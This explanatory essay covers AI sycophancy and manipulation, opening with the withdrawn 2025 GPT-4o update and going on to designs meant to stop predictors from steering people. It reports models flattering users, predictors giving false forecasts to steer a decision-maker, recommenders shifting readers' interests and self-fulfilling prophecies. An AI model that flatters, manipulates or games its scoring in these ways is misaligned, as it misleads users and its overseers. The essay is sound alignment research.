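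### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

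According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and data freshness. Tests on fixed sets of questions looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update based on the users' reactions.

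OpenAI's explanation of the cause is an inference, which it calls an early assessment. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings "likely" amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI was more definite and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates that statement to 29 April. Neither OpenAI statement reports retraining the model without the new reward, which would have tested the explanation directly.

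The trial with users was a poor check on this fault because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had become part of the training reward. An update that gained approval through flattery would therefore look like an improvement. The experiments on advice described earlier found that people rate sycophantic replies more highly.

OpenAI's account also does not show that the model changed anyone's judgement. Users who already liked being agreed with would have given the same ratings as users whom the model had made more confident or more dependent. To tell these possibilities apart, OpenAI would have had to randomly assign users to the old or new version and later ask both groups to judge the same replies.

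After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests before release and give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That weighting would penalise advice that users come to regret, but it would not penalise a system for converting Bob, because he is satisfied from the second step onwards.

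## Designs that predict influence without rewarding it

Training rewarded the chatbots and recommenders in the last section for changing people. Developers could respond by building systems that don't account for their own influence, but these would repeat the original error of predicting people as if the predictions had no effect on them. In the earlier invented example of a study assistant, 60% of students quit a course if they hear nothing, and 70% quit if the assistant tells them they probably will. Suppose also that 45% quit if the assistant offers help with the next assignment.

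An assistant that ignores its influence forecasts 60% in all three cases, so its forecasts give it no reason to offer help. An assistant that knows all three rates and is rewarded for accuracy has a reason to discourage students, because honest forecasts score best after the warning. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 after the warning, 0.24 after silence and 0.2475 after the offer of help.

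The harm comes from giving the forecaster a better score when students hear the warning. Knowing the three rates is harmless by itself, and a tutor would need them to see that offering help works best. Some designs remove both the knowledge and the reward, while others try to remove only the reward.

### Forecasts scored only when nobody reads them

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which answers questions as if nobody will read the answers. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides what happens next. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer. Occasionally the answer stays hidden, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic checker then waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. The reward is

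R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome, o is the answer and S is the score. Only hidden answers can earn anything, so the best answer is the expected outcome when nobody reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram. The world in which people read the answer has no effect on the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world.

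For the student, this oracle forecasts 60%, which is a marginal prediction by design. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured the resulting error by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody read the forecast, each company earned between 0 and 25. If people did read it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6, whereas a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero only on hidden forecasts. Even a perfectly trained oracle's published forecast is too low by 30% of what the company would have earned if the forecast had stayed hidden.

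For some questions, people want a forecast that ignores its own effect. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes to prove the answer wrong by acting on it. The paper proposes a variant in which answers are erased only inside the oracle's planning model, so nobody has to hide real answers.

A counterfactual oracle can also predict how a user would respond to a particular message, if someone else chooses the message in advance. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that a question about a medical treatment is useful only if somebody gives the treatment when an erasure occurs. Similarly, a tutor could use the oracle to predict how likely the student is to quit after an offer of help. In an erasure, the tutor would make the offer without seeing the forecast, and the checker would record whether the student quit. The oracle would learn to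 predict a 45% chance of quitting.

This procedure amounts to a randomised experiment and has similar drawbacks. To get a reliable forecast for the warning, the tutor would have to give the warning to some students. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if these happen in 1% of conversations, it learns nothing from the other 99%. After an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then be forecasting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. The checker must also be impossible to manipulate.

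Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, is scored on answers that people do read, but it can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. A chatbot built this way could learn how users react to each approved reply. It would still have an incentive to influence them, but fewer ways to do so. The list has to be short, and two answers that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Two oracles that each supplied five bits of a longer answer could produce 1,024 combinations that nobody had checked.

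### A predictor with no model of itself

A predictor might be safe if it did not model itself as a predictor. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes a system whose model of the world contains no concept of "me". A similar idea came up in a 2019 forum debate about whether a machine like the Predict-O-Matic would make self-fulfilling prophecies. The Predict-O-Matic is an imagined prediction machine in a parable by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski.

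John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a prediction machine called the Predict-O-Matic would not, by default, look for forecasts that stay true once published. Learning algorithms look for patterns in data about themselves as they do in any other data, so the machine might know that a Predict-O-Matic exists without treating it as special. He contrasted this with a stock analyst who expects a share to stay overpriced, realises before publishing that the forecast would make investors sell, and looks for a different forecast that would still hold after publication. Ordinary prediction does not include that extra search. He offered $100 for a clear account of what could still go wrong.

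Vanessa Kosoy replied with a model in which a predictor that assumes its predictions have no effect still ends up making self-fulfilling prophecies. Each round ends in outcome A or B. If the predictor predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it predicts B, B always happens. The predictor estimates how often B happens and predicts B that often. If it starts by predicting B half the time, B happens in 50.5% of rounds, because B also happens in 1% of the rounds where it predicts A. It then raises its estimate and predicts B more often, which makes B more common. Eventually it predicts B every time, even if B is the worse outcome for everyone.

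Lukas Finnveden objected that the machine's behaviour depends on how developers train it. If they train it on a fixed set of past events, its predictions cannot change the data used to score it, and he agreed that it would probably behave as John_Maxwell expected. If they let it predict the future and then train it on what happens, training will favour versions that find predictions that come true. In that case, developers might think they are doing ordinary supervised learning when their method is closer to reinforcement learning.

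Evan Hubinger doubted that the machine would stay unaware of itself. If its data described it well enough, it would need machinery to make predictions and separate machinery to model how it makes them. Training favours simple models, so it would tend to merge the two. John_Maxwell replied that training data are seldom about the model being trained. That reply is weaker for chatbots, because developers often train them on their own outputs and on conversations with earlier chatbots.

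The prize went to a commenter called Bunthut, whose machine does not identify itself as the box on its user's desk. It models the box crudely, as something that always makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. The user asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how well the user protects the records, which depends on the box's forecast. The machine predicts that the box would give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, because a worried user would keep more paper records and need more paperclips. That probability is also the correct forecast, so the machine gives it.

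In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell accepted that removing self-awareness is not enough. He suggested asking what would happen if everybody ignored the forecast, and then what would happen if people took a particular action. Bunthut had already pointed out a problem with the second question. If people mostly take that action because the system told them to, the answer describes the situations in which the system gives that advice. This is a conditional prediction, but the user needs an interventional one.

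A predictor with no model of itself could predict how a student would respond to a tutor's message, but it would not connect that prediction with its own replies. If its forecasts reached students and it later trained on the results, it could drift as Kosoy's machine does. The case for this design rests on argument, because nobody in the debate trained a model.

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* takes deliberate blindness to influence further. It describes an agent that chooses actions as if they could not affect any other agent, so that it has no reason to deceive anyone. Such an agent would plan as if nothing it said could change the student's chance of quitting.

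### Objectives that ignore one route of influence

A system can respond to a person's present state without being rewarded for changing it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path beside a river. The agent can do three things:

- It can take the long path, which earns 1 point because the ice cream has melted by the time it arrives.
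- It can take the short path, which earns 10 points if the person is in the river and achieves nothing if the person is in the way.
- It can barge the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but opens the short path.

An ordinary agent pushes the person aside, takes the short path and earns 10 points. The designers could add a penalty for pushing, but Farquhar and colleagues are concerned with cases where nobody can write down the right penalty, such as changes to political beliefs. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. In this example, the delicate part is the person's position.

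A path-specific objective scores each action as if the delicate part were in the state that some default action would have left it in. In this example, the default leaves the person on the path, so barging and then taking the short path scores zero, and the agent takes the long path for 1 point. If the person is already in the river for some other reason, actions are scored with the person there, and the agent takes the short path.

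Farquhar and colleagues checked this by making the path-specific agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes barged by accident. The agent then took the short path, and its average reward rose to 1.43. They also scored the agents with an 11-point penalty for barging that had not been part of their training. The ordinary agent scored a total of −1, and the path-specific agent scored 1 without random actions and 0.9 with them.

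They then returned to the simulated news service described in the last section. They treated readers' interests as delicate, and readers' loyalty to the service as something the recommender could legitimately try to earn. Population-based training scored each recommender as if it had not affected readers' interests. Across 100 runs, this slowed but did not stop the drift in interests, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed readers' interests, and accurate recommendations changed them faster because they showed each reader the same topics more often.

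This result shows the method's main limit, which Farquhar and colleagues discuss under the name *stability*. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended effects are harmless. If the articles a reader finds most interesting also radicalise that reader, a recommender with no incentive to radicalise anyone will still do so. Farquhar and colleagues note that a system's stability is hard to prove, and that several earlier proposals implicitly depend on it.

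To use the method, a chatbot's designers would have to decide which parts of a user's mind are delicate. Suppose they reward the study assistant when students stay on the course, and treat students' self-confidence as delicate. An offer of help lowers the quitting rate by 15 percentage points, 10 because students finish the assignment and 5 because they become more confident. The assistant should get credit for the 10 points but not the 5. If the designers treated all of a student's beliefs as delicate, the assistant would get no credit for teaching anything.

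An experiment that assigned the offer at random would measure only the total of 15 points. Farquhar and colleagues explain that beyond a single step, experiments generally cannot separate the two routes without further assumptions, such as those designers can build into a simulator. Choosing the default can also go wrong. One of the eight rules in the last section scores actions by the preferences a person would have had without the system, and it pushed Derek into poetry.

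An assistant with a path-specific objective can still use a full interventional forecast of the user's reply, because the objective changes only what earns a reward. But the assistant gives up any benefit that comes through the delicate part. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trained recommenders, but these were networks with 100 hidden units that served simulated readers, far simpler than a chatbot.

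### Competition between predictors

A tutor could also ask for a separate forecast for each possible message and then choose one. This shows how the student is likely to respond to each message, but a predictor rewarded for accuracy can gain by giving false forecasts that steer the tutor away from some messages. Suppose the tutor must either give the warning or offer help, and is trying to keep the student from quitting. If the forecasts are accurate, the tutor offers help, and the predictor's expected Brier score is 0.2475. If the predictor falsely forecasts that 80% of students quit after an offer of help, the tutor gives the warning instead. The predictor's accurate 70% forecast for the warning then gets a better expected score of 0.21, and the false forecast is never tested because the tutor doesn't offer help.

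Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with one predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the tutor always chooses the message with the best forecast. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, found a way around the problem by using two or more predictors. Each is scored on how much better it does than the average of the others:

score of predictor i = its own accuracy − average accuracy of the other predictors.

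If the tutor switches to a message with a more predictable result, every predictor's accuracy improves by the same amount. The differences between their accuracies do not change, so a predictor gets no extra reward for steering the tutor.

The tutor also needs a rule for when the predictors disagree. In Hudson's main version, it believes the most favourable forecast for each message. Suppose 45% of students would quit after an offer of help, but both predictors say 80%. The tutor gives the warning instead, and each predictor scores zero relative to the other. Either predictor could do better by reporting 45%. The tutor would believe it and offer help, and the dishonest predictor's expected Brier score would be worse than the honest one's by (0.80 − 0.45)² = 0.1225. The honest predictor would gain that amount, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium.

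Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the tutor chooses the best message and all the predictors are honest about it. They may still be somewhat wrong about messages the tutor does not choose, since nobody checks those forecasts. The tutor can extend the incentive for honesty to several acceptable messages by choosing among them at random, without having to use a harmful one. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike and all predictors alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring works, so developers are unlikely to arrive at it by accident.

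Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on trained models with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated network determined the chance of each outcome. Ordinary training rewarded models for influencing a simulated decision-maker's choice of action. Their accuracy on the chosen actions rose, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

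Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that models had already learned. In one version, a model competed against a copy that always made the same forecasts as the model. This worked about as well as removing the model's influence from the training signal, and Hudson notes that the two methods give nearly identical updates. Having the same model make two different forecasts removed more of the manipulation, and did so faster.

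Of the designs so far, this one predicts the user's response most directly, with one forecast for each message. However, it requires a second set of forecasts and gives less assurance about messages that nobody sends. The proofs also assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. The list of messages must be detailed enough as well. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not dishes. A forecast that the meal will be disappointing could lead the professor to order something cheap, so the forecast could still influence its own outcome.

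The decision-maker in the experiments had no information that the models lacked. If a human tutor chose messages partly by sensing a student's mood, that mood would be a confounder, and honest predictors could still be wrong about how students would respond to a chatbot that sent everyone the same message.

### Training on a fixed record

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that can forecast the effects of its own forecasts but is never trained on those effects. The predictor in the wider design, called Scientist AI, is trained on a fixed dataset to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from combining that dataset with a broad set of starting assumptions.

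The dataset separates facts from statements. If someone claims on a web page that a drug works, the dataset records that this source made the claim, and the predictor must estimate separately whether the drug works. This should make the predictor less likely to imitate what people say when it is asked what is true. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for converting data into this form but do not provide a finished method.

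The predictor treats every forecast that the system releases as an intervention. It must be able to answer questions of the form

Q(y | x, do(released forecast = q)),

meaning how likely y is in situation x if the system releases the forecast q. Adding the do() term may change the predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past. This is the same correction as in the prize-or-frog game.

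Bengio and colleagues use the term *consequence-invariant training* for a requirement that training must not reward, rank or select a predictor because of what happens after anyone uses its answers. This rules out choosing between saved versions of the predictor by how well they did in use. If researchers later observe the effects of a forecast, they can add them as ordinary records to a larger dataset for a new training run. The requirement formalizes Finnveden's distinction between training on fixed data and training on the future.

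Formally, training is consequence-invariant if it would proceed in the same way if possible futures that the starting assumptions treat as equally likely were relabelled. One such relabelling swaps heads and tails in every future coin toss. A training rule that favoured a predictor because its forecasts led to more heads would fail this test, because after the swap it would favour a different predictor.

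In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and if a predictor forecasts any chance between 25% and 75% that it will move up, that becomes the actual chance. Accuracy therefore doesn't determine which forecast to give, and a predictor could steer the number towards 10 by forecasting 75% when it is below 10 and 25% when it is above. A predictor that treats up and down symmetrically cannot do this, because any pull towards 10 when the number is positive must be matched by an equal pull towards −10 when it is negative. It could still steer the number towards zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged. The protection therefore depends on which outcomes the starting assumptions treat as interchangeable.

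Separate software decides which forecasts to release. It searches for a forecast that the predictor estimates to be a fixed point. If there are several, as in the bank-run example, the software must choose between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. If there is none, as in the phone-call example, it can release the forecast closest to being one, though that forecast will be wrong. The software also withholds a forecast if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the chance of a specified harm by too much.

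This design could answer the question about the student directly, with 70% for the warning and 45% for the offer of help, if its data supported those figures, but a fixed dataset may not. The tariff company's logs, for example, fitted three accounts of its influence equally well. A predictor that considered them equally likely would average their forecasts, and the result might match none of them. The average would accurately summarize the evidence but be a poor guide to what those customers would do. The system also cannot learn from its own conversations until the next training run. Bengio and colleagues make a theoretical case for the design and do not report a trained predictor.

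### The safety bound and its limits

A predictor trained in this way could still be dangerous by chance. Bengio and colleagues count it as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They prove that

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The definition of R groups randomly initialised predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in a group. As an invented example, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made such predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

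The proof takes a few lines once C is assumed to exist, so the safety case depends on both numbers being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They call the figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

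Independence is a poor assumption for this kind of harm, because a single mistaken belief, such as that agreeing with a distressed user is harmless, could lead a predictor to make all 10,000 errors at once. If the dataset supported that belief, the theorem would not count the resulting harm, because it measures danger by the ideal predictor's estimates and not by what happens to users.

The argument that C is small rests on consequence-invariant training, which gives no direct signal favouring dangerous predictors. Hudson describes how a model trained only on historical data could still come to steer outcomes, by generalising badly once it is in use and knows that it can affect them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice, and that it is hard to certify consequence-invariant training from a system's behaviour. Finding many dangerous predictors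 with similar losses would refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not prove it.

The safety case also assumes that the ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail over a whole period of use. Even if each answer adds an acceptable risk, the total risk from many answers could be unacceptable. The guarantee does not cover adversarial questions, interactions between several predictors, or agents built around the predictor.

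It also leaves out deliberate misuse. A shop could ask for the chance that a customer will buy after each of 1,000 sales pitches, then send the one with the highest forecast. The predictor would not be rewarded for the sale, and its forecasts could be honest, but the shop would still be using them to manipulate the customer. Competing predictors would be just as useful for this, since Hudson's scoring rule ensures honest forecasts for whoever chooses the pitch.
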